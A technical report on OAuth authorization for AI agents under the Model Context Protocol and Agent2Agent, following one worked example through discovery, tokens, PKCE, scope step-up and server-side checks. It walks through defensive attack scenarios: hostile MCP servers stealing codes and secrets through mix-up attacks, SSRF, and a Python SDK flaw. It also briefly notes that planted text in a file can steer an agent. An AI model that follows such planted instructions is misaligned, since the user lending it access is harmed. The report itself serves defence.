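# Authorization for AI agents under the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol

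## The parties, the tokens and the two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications can use outside tools and data, such as a file store, a calendar or a company database. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and in July 2026 Claude's directory alone listed more than 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects AI agents to one another. Google introduced it in 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. Requests over either protocol can read or change private data, so both need authorization. Authorization determines who may make which request, who grants that permission, and how the receiving service checks it.

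### Agents, clients and servers

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and ordinary code carries it out. The model only produces text, so to call a tool, it writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, which the surrounding application sends to the service that offers the tool.

In MCP, the host is the AI application, a client is the component inside it that maintains a connection to one server, and a server is a program that provides tools or data. Model Context Protocol gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The editor is the host, and it creates one client object to connect to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another to connect to a local file server. The difference between host and client rarely matters for authorization, so from here on "client" means the whole application that asks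 for a token and uses it.

This report uses one example throughout. Ana works for a company and keeps a folder of supplier contracts. She asks an assistant application, the client, to find the contracts that expire this year. The assistant connects to a files server, an MCP server at https://mcp.example.com. The files server stores nothing itself and calls its downstream service, a storage API at https://api.storage.example. Later the assistant sends the contracts over A2A to a specialist agent for review.

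An A2A agent is a service that accepts work from other agents. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes these agents as independent and "potentially opaque", meaning a caller may see an agent's answers without seeing its model, tools or memory. A tool on the files server performs one defined operation, whereas the specialist agent receives a task and works out how to do it, perhaps with MCP tools of its own. Tyk's *A2A protocol* describes a typical division of labour in which a personnel agent delegates interview scheduling to a calendar agent over A2A, and the calendar agent looks up free slots with a calendar tool over MCP.

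None of these programs has its own right to Ana's contracts, so the assistant has to borrow part of hers. The crude way is for Ana to hand over her password, as many web applications asked their users to do around 2010. In *Evolution, not Revolution*, a set of slides for a developers' meeting, Parecki (2026) calls this the password anti-pattern and asks how a user would revoke one application's access, and whether the user trusts the application not to store the password. Agents add another reason to lend only part of her access, because a model chooses its actions partly based on text it has just read, and a sentence planted in one of the contracts can steer it. If the files server enforces a read-only limit, the limit holds whatever request the model produces.

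### Logging in, granting access and the four OAuth roles

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. Ana authenticates when she logs in, and she authorizes the assistant when she agrees to let it read her files. Aaron Parecki, who works on identity standards at Okta, found the two mixed up in early discussions of MCP. The protocol's own diagram had a single box for "User logs in and authorizes", which Parecki (2025) split in two in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*. OAuth, the standard MCP builds on, covers only authorization, so Ana can log in with a password, a passkey or her employer's single sign-on without changing the rest of the arrangement.

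The two steps also produce different tokens. According to *OAuth for MCP* (Parecki, 2025), an ID token gives the application information about the user's login, while an access token lets the application make API requests. The files server needs an access token. Its error codes are divided in a similar way. Under the Model Context Protocol's current *Authorization* rules, a server returns 401 when the token is missing or invalid and 403 when the token is valid but its permissions are insufficient.

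OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to a service without giving it a password. It has four roles.

| OAuth role | What it does | In Ana's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource owner | Controls the data and grants access to it | Ana |
| Client | Asks for an access token and uses it | The assistant application |
| Authorization server | Authenticates the user, records consent, issues tokens | A login service at https://auth.example.com |
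| Resource server | Holds the data or tools and accepts tokens | The files server at https://mcp.example.com |

A program's role depends on the connection, so one program can have several roles. When the files server calls the storage API, the files server is the client, the storage API is the resource server, and the call needs a separate token. The first row is also not fully settled, because the contracts belong to Ana's employer, and Parecki argues that for company data an administrator should ideally give the consent.

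### What a token contains

Once Ana has agreed, the authorization server issues an access token to the assistant. MCP does not fix the token's format. A common one is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which consists of a header, a payload and a signature, separated by dots. The header and payload are JSON in a text encoding that anyone can reverse, so a JWT is no place for secrets. Decoded, the payload of Ana's token could look like this:

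```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "scope": "files:read"
}
```

Each entry is a claim, a statement for which the issuer vouches.

- `iss` is the issuer, the authorization server that made the token. The files server must already trust this issuer.
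- `sub` is the subject, here Ana. The identifier means something only together with the issuer, since another issuer could use "ana-4821" for someone else.
- `aud` is the audience, the service for which the authorization server issued the token. The storage API should refuse this token, because its own address is not there.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. That is one hour after `iat`, the time of issue.
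- `scope` lists the permissions. With `files:read` the assistant can read and cannot write. The scope is a ceiling: it does not open files that Ana could not open herself, and the files server still has to apply its own access rules.

The remaining claim, `client_id`, identifies the assistant. The signature protects all the claims. If someone changes `files:read` to `files:write`, the signature no longer matches, and a server that checks it will reject the token.

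An opaque token is a random string with no readable content. The authorization server keeps the information about the token in its own records, so the files server must make an extra request to get it. But the authorization server can cancel an opaque token immediately, whereas a JWT that the files server checks only locally keeps working until it expires. MCP allows both kinds. Its June 2025 authorization rules require a server to check that the audience claim names it, or to verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

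The tokens in MCP's standard flow, readable or not, are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The assistant sends its token with every request in an HTTP header (`Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token) and must never put it in a web address. A thief who copies the token from a log file can use it until it expires, and to the files server the thief's requests look like the assistant's. Short lifetimes reduce the damage. A fuller remedy is proof of possession, in which the sender must also prove that it holds a secret key bound to the token. MCP's maintainers have not finished that work. Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* (August 2026) lists completing one such method, DPoP, among its priorities.

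### Where the MCP rules apply

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can conform to the protocol and still answer anonymous requests. But Model Context Protocol strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle a user's own data, need an audit trail, require user consent, limit usage per user or operate in a company with strict access controls. Ana's files server meets several of these conditions.

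The detailed rules cover connections over HTTP, and even there the general instruction to follow them is a "should". They do not cover a local server, which the client starts as a process on the same machine and communicates with through standard input and output (stdio). Such a server should take its credentials from its environment, for example an API key that Ana has put in a configuration file. There is then no consent screen and no token audience to check. Unless Ana restricts the process, it also runs with all the permissions of her account on the computer.

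The MCP specification also does not cover how a server authenticates itself to the services it calls, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) points out, although the server must not reuse the client's token to do so. Dhamsania (2026) writes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that MCP never standardized how callers prove who they are or what they may access. That has been wrong for remote servers since March 2025, although these gaps give the claim some support.

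### How the rules changed

The first release of the Model Context Protocol, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization rules, so every developer had to devise their own. The revision of 26 March 2025 added what Model Context Protocol (2025) called "a comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1".

That first framework treated the MCP server as its own authorization server. Model Context Protocol (2025) allowed a separate one, but the lookup procedure made this harder. A client removed the path from the MCP server's address and looked on that host for a description of the login and token addresses. If it found none, it used fixed paths on the same host, such as `/authorize` and `/token`. If users had their accounts with another company, the MCP server had to send them there to log in, collect the company's token, create a second token for the MCP client, and keep the two securely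 linked through expiry and renewal.

Developers objected to the amount of security code this required. In den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, one of the people behind the June change describes running into obstacles while trying to connect MCP to GitHub and Microsoft's Entra ID, and says that most developers are not security experts and should not need to be. Parecki thought the problem was smaller than the complaints suggested. OAuth had always allowed the two roles to run separately, so mostly only the lookup had to change. A separate authorization server could also be simple. PayPal's had no login page and redirected users to the ordinary PayPal login.

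The other motive was to prevent token theft by a hostile server. In April 2025, *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers* (localden, 2025) proposed that clients name the server for which they request a token. A reviewer objected that this was optional in OAuth and that many authorization servers did not support it. The reply described a user who has connected a client to Google's MCP server and to an unofficial Spotify server run by an attacker. The Spotify server answers a request by demanding a Google token that can read Drive files, and a naive client fetches the token from Google and sends it to the attacker. If the client has to tell Google that the token is for the Spotify server, Google can refuse. Another reviewer pointed out that an authorization server may ignore the extra field and issue the token anyway, and that the client cannot tell when this happens.

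The revision of 18 June 2025 adopted both ideas. It classified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers and required clients to name the target server in every token request, whether or not the authorization server supports the field, so the weak point the reviewer identified remains. According to Parecki (2025), MCP servers no longer issue tokens or log users in. Parecki also wrote of a dedicated authorization server "separate from the MCP Server", which is slightly stronger than the specification, since one operator may still host both. The developers of Ana's files server can therefore leave logins, consent and token issuance to an existing product and write only the code that checks tokens.

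Later revisions kept this division of roles. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, through a description file at a web address, and let servers request further scopes as needed. The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated the older method, automatic registration. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now also check that the issuer named in a login response, if there is one, matches the issuer they expected, and must not use credentials from one authorization server at another. The same revision removed protocol-level sessions, so a server can no longer wrongly accept an MCP session in place of the token, which clients already had to send with every request.

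Anyone judging a live server should first find out which revision its developers followed. A server written in spring 2025 may still issue its own tokens, and the March 2025 revision had no explicit rule about token audience. The July 2026 revision is current, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives a target date of 30 March 2027 for its successor.

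### How A2A differs

MCP prescribes a particular profile of OAuth for remote servers that use authorization, while A2A lets each agent choose its authentication schemes. An agent lists the schemes it accepts in its Agent Card, a JSON file published at a standard address. Tyk's *A2A security* describes the fields that hold this list. The caller obtains a suitable credential outside the protocol and sends it in an HTTP header. The credential may be an OAuth token, a user name and password, or an API key, as the examples in cybersecurity-notes' *A2A* show.

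In practice, authorization under the two protocols can look similar. In NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit*, a calculator agent lists OAuth in its agent card, the calling assistant reads the card and sends the user to an authorization server, and the calculator validates the resulting JWT. But Ana's specialist agent could require an API key instead. The assistant would then need to support that scheme too, and an ordinary API key contains no audience, expiry time or reference to Ana.

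## How an MCP client finds the authorization server and gets a token

When Ana adds the files server to her assistant, the assistant has only the server's address, https://mcp.example.com. It has no token and cannot yet identify the authorization server that issues them, which may never have interacted with the assistant before. MCP's procedure lets the assistant find this information while connecting, so Ana can connect an application to a server even if their developers have had no contact. The drawback is that the assistant follows the server's directions before establishing that the server is trustworthy.

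### From the refused request to the login service

The assistant begins with an ordinary MCP request that carries no token. The files server refuses it and attaches directions (shortened here):

```http
POST / HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com

HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
                         resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
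```

The `scope` value names the permission the request needed. The other value is the address of the server's protected resource metadata, a small JSON file in the format defined by RFC 9728 (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards). Every MCP server that follows the authorization rules must publish this file. If the 401 response contains no address, the client looks for the file at the standard location.

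```http
GET /.well-known/oauth-protected-resource HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "resource": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"],
  "scopes_supported": ["files:read"],
  "bearer_methods_supported": ["header"]
}
```

RFC 9728 requires the client to discard the file if its `resource` value does not identify the server the client called. The file may list several authorization servers, and the client chooses one. An MCP server may also list itself. A vulnerability record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a sample server that lists itself and also acts as an OAuth client to Microsoft's Entra ID. This makes it an MCP proxy server, a type of server that has its own consent problem.

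The assistant now knows the issuer, https://auth.example.com, and needs its login and token addresses. These are in a second JSON file, the authorization server metadata. For an issuer without a path, the client first tries `/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server` and then `/.well-known/openid-configuration`, where providers of OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, publish theirs. Model Context Protocol gives three addresses for an issuer with a path, such as `https://auth.example.com/tenant1`. The client inserts each of the two standard parts before `tenant1`, and then tries the OpenID part after it. Ana's authorization server answers at the first address:

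```json
{
  "issuer": "https://auth.example.com",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/token",
  "response_types_supported": ["code"],
  "scopes_supported": ["files:read", "files:write", "offline_access"],
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
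}
```

Before using the file, the client must check that the `issuer` is identical to the one for which it fetched the file, and that `code_challenge_methods_supported` is present. The second field shows that the server supports PKCE, a protection for the login step. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a client to refuse to continue if that field is missing. The OpenID Connect format does not define the field, although providers commonly include it, so a login service that works with other clients can fail with MCP clients because it omits the field.

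### How the client identifies itself

The authorization server must identify the application making the request so that it can show Ana the application's name and return the result to the right place. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* describes three ways for a client to obtain a client ID, and the order in which a client that supports all three should try them.

The first method is prior registration, in which the assistant's developers register with the operator of the authorization server and receive a client ID, often with a secret. This gives the operator a chance to examine the application, so a company that wants only approved assistants to access its contracts will prefer it. But it does not scale to an assistant that can connect to any server its users find. Ana could also register the application herself and paste the details into its settings. The assistant asks her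 for these details only if every other method fails.

If no such registration exists, the client should use a Client ID Metadata Document, provided the authorization server's metadata shows support for it. The client ID is then itself a web address, at which the developers publish a description of the client. For Ana's assistant, a desktop application, the file at https://assistant.example/client.json could be:

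```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The address must use HTTPS and include a path. When the authorization server receives such an address as a client identifier, it fetches the file, checks that the `client_id` inside matches the address exactly, and accepts only the return addresses listed in `redirect_uris`. Developers don't have to register the client, and the same identifier works at every authorization server that supports the method. Operators can also set a policy that accepts clients from some domains and refuses others. However, developers have to keep the file online, and the authorization server has to fetch an address supplied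 by a client it doesn't know.

Dynamic Client Registration is the fallback. The client posts its name and return addresses to a registration address, and the authorization server creates a record and returns a new client ID. This lets a client register with a server it has no prior relationship with, and many existing authorization servers support it. Model Context Protocol's registration page marks the method as deprecated without giving a reason. Duende Software, which sells authorization servers, gives one in *CIMD vs DCR*: the method leaves "a growing pile of orphaned client records". A client that reinstalls or loses its stored identifier registers again, and the server has no easy way to tell which old records are dead. The client can also put any name on its record, because the name isn't tied to a domain.

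If a client omits its `application_type` during dynamic registration, an authorization server that follows OpenID Connect assumes the client is a web application and may reject a return address on the user's own machine. The July 2026 revision therefore requires clients to state the type, which the Agentic AI Foundation lists among the revision's authorization changes. Desktop and command-line programs should state `native`. Dynamic registration is deprecated but remains available for authorization servers that cannot read metadata documents.

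A metadata document ties an identifier to a domain, but not to a particular program on Ana's computer. The address `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback` (or the same with `localhost`) refers to whatever program is listening on port 3000 of her machine. A malicious program on her laptop can start a login with the assistant's public client ID, listen on that port and receive the result. Ana sees the assistant's real name and domain on the consent page, because the authorization server fetched the real metadata document. PKCE does not prevent this, because the malicious program started the login and holds the matching secret.

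The Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to show the host name of the return address clearly. It recommends an extra warning when a client has only localhost addresses, and allows servers to demand further proof of the client's identity. The warning is a weak defence because legitimate desktop assistants trigger it too, and users will learn to click past it. A hosted web application can avoid the problem by using a return address on its own domain.

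### Consent, the code and PKCE

The assistant now opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The address, split into lines for reading, carries the whole request:

```text
https://auth.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A3000%2Fcallback
  &scope=files%3Aread
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com
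  &state=k7Qp2xV9mT4c
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The `resource` parameter, from RFC 8707, names the MCP server the token is for. The client must send it in both the authorization request and the token request. The value must be a full address with a scheme and no `#` fragment, so `mcp.example.com` alone is invalid. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should give the most specific address they can, including a path where one host runs several MCP servers, and should omit a trailing slash unless it is meaningful. An authorization server that supports the parameter writes the address into the token as its audience, and the files server checks it there. Developers should settle on one spelling early, because a token for `https://mcp.example.com/` may fail a strict comparison with `https://mcp.example.com`.

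Ana logs in, sees that Example Assistant wants to read her files, and agrees. The authorization server does not put the token in the browser's address bar, where the history would store it. It sends the browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code:

```text
http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  ?code=c81f3e0b7a
  &state=k7Qp2xV9mT4c
  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Fauth.example.com
```

The assistant compares `state` with the random value it sent. If they differ, the response belongs to another login, perhaps one an attacker started, and the assistant should discard the response.

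Another program on the machine might still intercept the code. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless by itself. Before opening the browser, the assistant creates a long random string, the verifier, and sends only its SHA-256 hash, the challenge. The values here are the worked example from the PKCE standard, RFC 7636:

```text
code_verifier  = dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
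code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))
               = E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

The authorization server stores the challenge with the code. To collect the token, the assistant has to reveal the verifier:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=c81f3e0b7a
&redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A3000%2Fcallback
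&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fclient.json
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com
```

(The line breaks in the body are again only for readability.) The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the stored challenge. An attacker who saw the browser's traffic has the code and the challenge, but cannot compute the verifier from its hash. PKCE also stops an attacker from inserting a code from a different login into the assistant's callback, because that code belongs to a different challenge. The standard also has a `plain` method, which sends the verifier itself as the challenge, but MCP clients must use the hashed method, `S256`, when technically capable.

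If everything matches, the authorization server returns the token:

```json
{
  "access_token": "eyJhbGciOi...",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "files:read",
  "refresh_token": "r-5d20c9..."
}
```

The assistant repeats its original request, this time with the access token, and gets its answer. After an hour, it can use the refresh token to get a new access token without making Ana log in again. A client can ask for a refresh token by adding the scope `offline_access` if the authorization server lists it, but must be prepared not to receive one. MCP servers should leave that scope out of their own lists, because a server like the files server doesn't need the assistant to stay logged in. Each time a client without a secret, such as this one, uses a refresh token, the authorization server must issue a new one, which limits how long a stolen copy stays useful.

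### Choosing scopes and widening them later

The assistant asked for `files:read` because that scope was in the 401 response, which is the preferred source. If the response doesn't include a scope, the client should request everything in the `scopes_supported` list of the protected resource metadata. If that list is missing too, the client should omit the `scope` parameter. Falling back to `scopes_supported` is safe only if the server's developers limit the list to the minimum needed for basic use. If they list every permission the server supports, clients that use the fallback will request them all on first contact.

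Suppose Ana next asks the assistant to save a summary in the contracts folder. Its token is valid but covers only reading, so the files server answers with a different challenge:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:write",
                         error="insufficient_scope",
                         resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
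```

The assistant should now send Ana back to the authorization server for a token with more permissions, which MCP calls step-up authorization. It requests the union of the scopes it requested before and those in the new challenge, here `files:read files:write`. It must not simply copy the scope from the challenge, because the server has to list only what this one operation needs, not what the client already had. If the assistant requested only `files:write`, its new token would let it save the summary but not open the contracts. The next read would fail with a 403 listing `files:read`, and if the assistant copied that challenge too, it would lose the write permission. Ana would have to go through one consent page after another.

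Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should name all the scopes an operation needs in a single challenge, because naming them one at a time requires a separate login for each. They must also recognise when a broad scope includes a narrower one, so that they do not ask a client with full access to obtain read access. Clients should retry only a few times before treating the failure as permanent.

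The union rule weakens least privilege. A client's permissions grow with every new operation and nothing in the procedure reduces them, so after some weeks Ana's assistant may still hold write access that it needed only once. The client must also treat the scopes in the MCP server's challenge as authoritative, so the server can request more access than the operation needs. Only Ana, at the consent page, or the authorization server's policy can block that request.

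### Clients without a user

A nightly job that looks for expiring contracts has nobody to click on a consent page. It can use client credentials, an OAuth method in which the client presents its own identity directly to the token address:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Authorization: Basic <encoded client ID and secret>
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=client_credentials&scope=files%3Aread&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com
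```

The client credentials flow uses no browser, authorization code or PKCE. The token represents the job rather than Ana, so an administrator has to decide in advance which folders the job may read. Early MCP rules mentioned this method, but later revisions dropped it and no longer covered automated clients. McAdams (2025) pointed out this gap in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, which proposed restoring the method. It returned as an optional extension, described in Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials*. Instead of a shared secret, the job can present a JWT signed with a private key, typically one that its hosting platform issues, according to the Python library's reference page, Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*. When such a client receives a 403 challenge, it may request more scopes or give up immediately.

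### How a hostile server misdirects a client

Suppose Ana also connects the assistant to a free translation server run by an attacker. The attacker controls the server's 401 response and protected resource metadata, so they choose which authorization server the assistant contacts. In a mix-up attack, the attacker uses the real login page, because Ana might notice a fake one.

The attacker's translation server names an authorization server that the attacker also controls. That server's metadata lists the attacker's token address but the genuine login page, https://auth.example.com/authorize. Ana sees her company's login page and the assistant's real name, and she agrees. The real authorization server sends a code to the assistant. The assistant treats the code as coming from the attacker's authorization server, so it sends the code and the PKCE verifier to the attacker's token address. The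 attacker can then use both to get a token from the real server. PKCE protects a code from someone who intercepts it, but it doesn't help here because the assistant sends the attacker the verifier too.

The `resource` parameter can block this version of the attack, because the assistant would be requesting a token for a translation service that Ana's authorization server does not recognize. But the attacker can get around this by first sending Ana to their own page, which rewrites the parameter and forwards her to the real login.

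RFC 9207 supplies a better defence, the `iss` value in the callback. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer from the metadata it has validated. When the response arrives, it follows Model Context Protocol's four cases:

| Metadata promises `iss` | `iss` in the response | What the client does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer and rejects a mismatch |
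| Yes | Absent | Rejects the response |
| No, or no statement | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer and rejects a mismatch |
| No, or no statement | Absent | Proceeds |

In the attack on Ana, the client recorded the attacker's issuer but receives `iss=https://auth.example.com`. The two differ, so the client stops before it sends the code anywhere. The third row applies here because the promise in the first column comes from the metadata that the client selected, which the attacker wrote, and the attacker will leave the promise out. The Model Context Protocol presents that row only as an accommodation for servers that send `iss` before they update their metadata.

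The attack still works in the fourth row, where Ana's real authorization server sends no `iss` and the assistant has nothing to compare. Under the July 2026 revision, authorization servers "should" send `iss` but don't have to. A later revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make it compulsory. A company choosing an authorization server for MCP can already ask for one that sends it.

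The client compares the two issuers character by character. It must not remove a trailing slash, change letter case or drop a default port to make them match. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth clients*, part of the Python library's documentation, warns developers who write their own callback code to pass on `state` and `iss` exactly as they arrived. The check also applies to error responses, and if the issuers don't match, the client must not display the error text.

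All this depends on the recorded issuer coming from authentic metadata. An attacker can publish metadata that names the real https://auth.example.com as `issuer` but lists the attacker's token address. The client then records the real issuer, the real login page returns the same value, and the `iss` check passes. Only the earlier check on the metadata catches this, because the `issuer` doesn't match the server the client fetched the file from, so a client needs both checks.

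In early 2026, a penetration tester using the alias Elliot Belt found neither check in the Python library for MCP. For *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, Belt built a malicious server and a client that used the library's own parsing functions, and captured the authorization code, the verifier and the client secret. The demonstration used the attacker's own login page in place of a real provider's and ended with the capture, so it did not show that a real provider would accept the stolen code. Belt proposed a third check, that the login, token and registration addresses share the issuer's host. This would break some legitimate providers, such as Google, whose issuer is at accounts.google.com and whose token address is at oauth2.googleapis.com.

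#### Credentials sent to the wrong authorization server

Leaking a long-lived client secret is worse than leaking a single authorization code. Suppose the assistant registered with https://auth.example.com and stored the resulting secret under the name of the files server. If the files server's metadata later listed a different authorization server, because an attacker had broken in or the company had changed supplier, a client that looked up the secret by that name would send it to the new address. To enforce the July 2026 ban on such reuse, Model Context Protocol requires clients to store credentials under the issuer that gave them and to register again when the authorization server changes. If the credentials were registered manually, the client should show an error instead. These precautions are unnecessary for a client ID that is a web address, because it is public and each authorization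 server looks it up afresh.

#### Metadata addresses inside a private network

During discovery, the client fetches addresses chosen by an untrusted server. A malicious server can set `resource_metadata` to `http://169.254.169.254/`, where many cloud providers offer credentials to the machines they host, or to an administration page behind a company's firewall. The attacker cannot reach these addresses, but the client may be able to. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), and it does not require the user to log in.

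The client does not normally send the fetched page back to the attacker. According to Belt, information leaks mostly indirectly, through response times and error messages, which can reveal which internal machines exist. This is less serious than a stolen token, although some internal services act on a simple request. The danger is greater for an assistant hosted in a company's data centre than for one on a home laptop. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springaicommunity/Mcp-Client-Security package* (2026) records a case in a security library for Spring AI, a Java framework. With dynamic registration enabled, the client fetched discovery addresses without checking whether they were malicious or internal.

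A client should resolve each host name, refuse private and machine-local addresses, and repeat the check after every redirect. Developers who test against a server on their own computer need an exception, which should be off by default in a hosted product. Authorization servers face the same problem, because they fetch a Client ID Metadata Document from an address that the client chooses.

### The September 2026 flaw in the Python SDK

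Most developers leave these checks to a software development kit (SDK), a library that implements the protocol. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported on 29 September that MCP's official Python SDK had not always performed these checks. Citing the maintainers' security advisory, it described how a malicious MCP server could direct a client to send its secret, authorization code and PKCE verifier to an address the attacker controlled. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, went further than Belt by exchanging the stolen credentials for a valid access token in a test.

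| SDK line | Affected versions | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The flaw affected applications that used the SDK as a client over HTTP with one of its OAuth components, held credentials for a real login service, and could connect to a server outside their control. It did not affect MCP servers built with the SDK, local stdio clients or clients that attached their own tokens. The maintainers rated its severity 7.5 out of 10 for automated clients and 6.5 for clients that need a person to start the login.

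Version 2.0.0 of the MCP Python SDK was vulnerable even though it checked the issuer. On 31 July 2026, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026) listed it as the only client in its comparison that validated the issuer. According to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the vulnerability arose partly because the SDK had, since 2.0, checked the issuer for servers that publish protected resource metadata but skipped the check on the older route for servers that do not. An attacker who runs the server can therefore avoid the check by not publishing the metadata.

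The fixed versions, released on 7 September, check the issuer on both routes. They also stop if the metadata request fails with a server error, whereas earlier versions fell back to the older route. On the 1.x line, version 1.30.0 stores client registrations by issuer.

For automated clients, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". A job that uses client credentials opens no login page, so it never receives an `iss` value to compare. The MCP server names the authorization server, which may belong to an attacker even if its metadata is consistent. Only the developer knows where the job's secret came from. Once the developer records this in the `issuer` setting, for example `issuer="https://auth.example.com"`, the SDK refuses to send the secret elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's sample code for such clients now includes the issuer.

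This applies to `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`. The older `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` has no such setting, so its users have to move to one of the other two. Version 1.30.0 warns about a missing issuer, but Python hides that type of warning by default, and Releasebot's notes show that the setting becomes compulsory only in version 3.0. A team can therefore install the fix, see no warning and remain exposed.

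The Hacker News also advises users to clear stored client registrations once after upgrading, because old ones are not tied to an issuer. Anyone whose client may have connected to an untrusted server should change the client's secret and revoke its tokens. Automated dependency checks may miss the flaw, since it had no number in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities when the news appeared. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026) has no entry for it either.

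GitLab lists a related flaw in the same SDK, in which clients followed HTTP redirects to other hosts and sent them secret headers and request bodies. This can expose credentials even when the issuer check is correct, because the client contacts the right address and then sends its credentials wherever the redirect points. The TypeScript SDK had the same flaw. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), that SDK's client could forward OAuth requests containing refresh tokens and client secrets to another domain, and the maintainers disclosed the problem on 20 October. Versions 1.32.0 of the older package and 2.3.0 of the newer client package fix it without requiring users to change any settings.

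## How an MCP server checks a token

The assistant now sends Ana's token with every request. The Model Context Protocol requires the files server, as the MCP server, to validate the token before processing each request and to refuse any token issued for another service. The authorization server issues tokens and can provide information about them later, but it does not see the requests. A company may also put a gateway, a proxy that filters traffic, in front of its MCP servers. The gateway can reject bad requests early, but the files server still has to check the token, because a request may reach it without passing through the gateway.

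Checks can be missed when each party relies on another to do them. Suppose the gateway verifies signatures and leaves the audience check to the server, while the server's developers believe the gateway checks everything. A token issued for another service then passes both. If the files server forwards it, the storage API may accept it too, because it trusts the files server to have validated it. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes this risk. According to WorkOS (2026), developers still widely omit audience validation on the server side.

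### The checks in order

The files server should not trust a token until it has verified the signature. The token's header names a signing algorithm and a key, for example `{"alg": "ES256", "kid": "key-7"}`. The server finds the public key with that identifier in the authorization server's published key list and uses it to verify the signature. The address of the key list is in the `jwks_uri` field of the metadata. The files server should accept only algorithms on its own list, because an attacker can write anything in the header, including `none` as the algorithm. It should also take the address of the key list from its own configuration, never from the token.

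The server must then check that the `iss` claim matches the issuer the operator configured. A server that trusts two issuers has to keep their keys separate, or one issuer could sign tokens in the other's name. The server next checks the audience and the expiry time, usually allowing a clock difference of a minute or less for the expiry time.

The remaining checks depend on the request. The server needs a table that maps each tool to the scope it requires. In this example, `search_files` and `read_file` need `files:read`, while `save_file` and `delete_file` need `files:write`. The server refuses calls to any tool missing from the table. Finally, it checks whether Ana may open this particular contract, because the scope does not determine which files she may open.

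Suppose that Ana has also let a backup program use the storage API directly. The same authorization server issued that program's token:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://api.storage.example",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "client_id": "https://backup.example/client.json",
  "scope": "files:read"
}
```

At 09:20 UTC the files server receives two `read_file` calls for the same supplier contract. One carries the assistant's token, and the other carries the backup program's token, which someone has stolen.

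| Check | What the files server requires | Assistant's token | Backup program's token |
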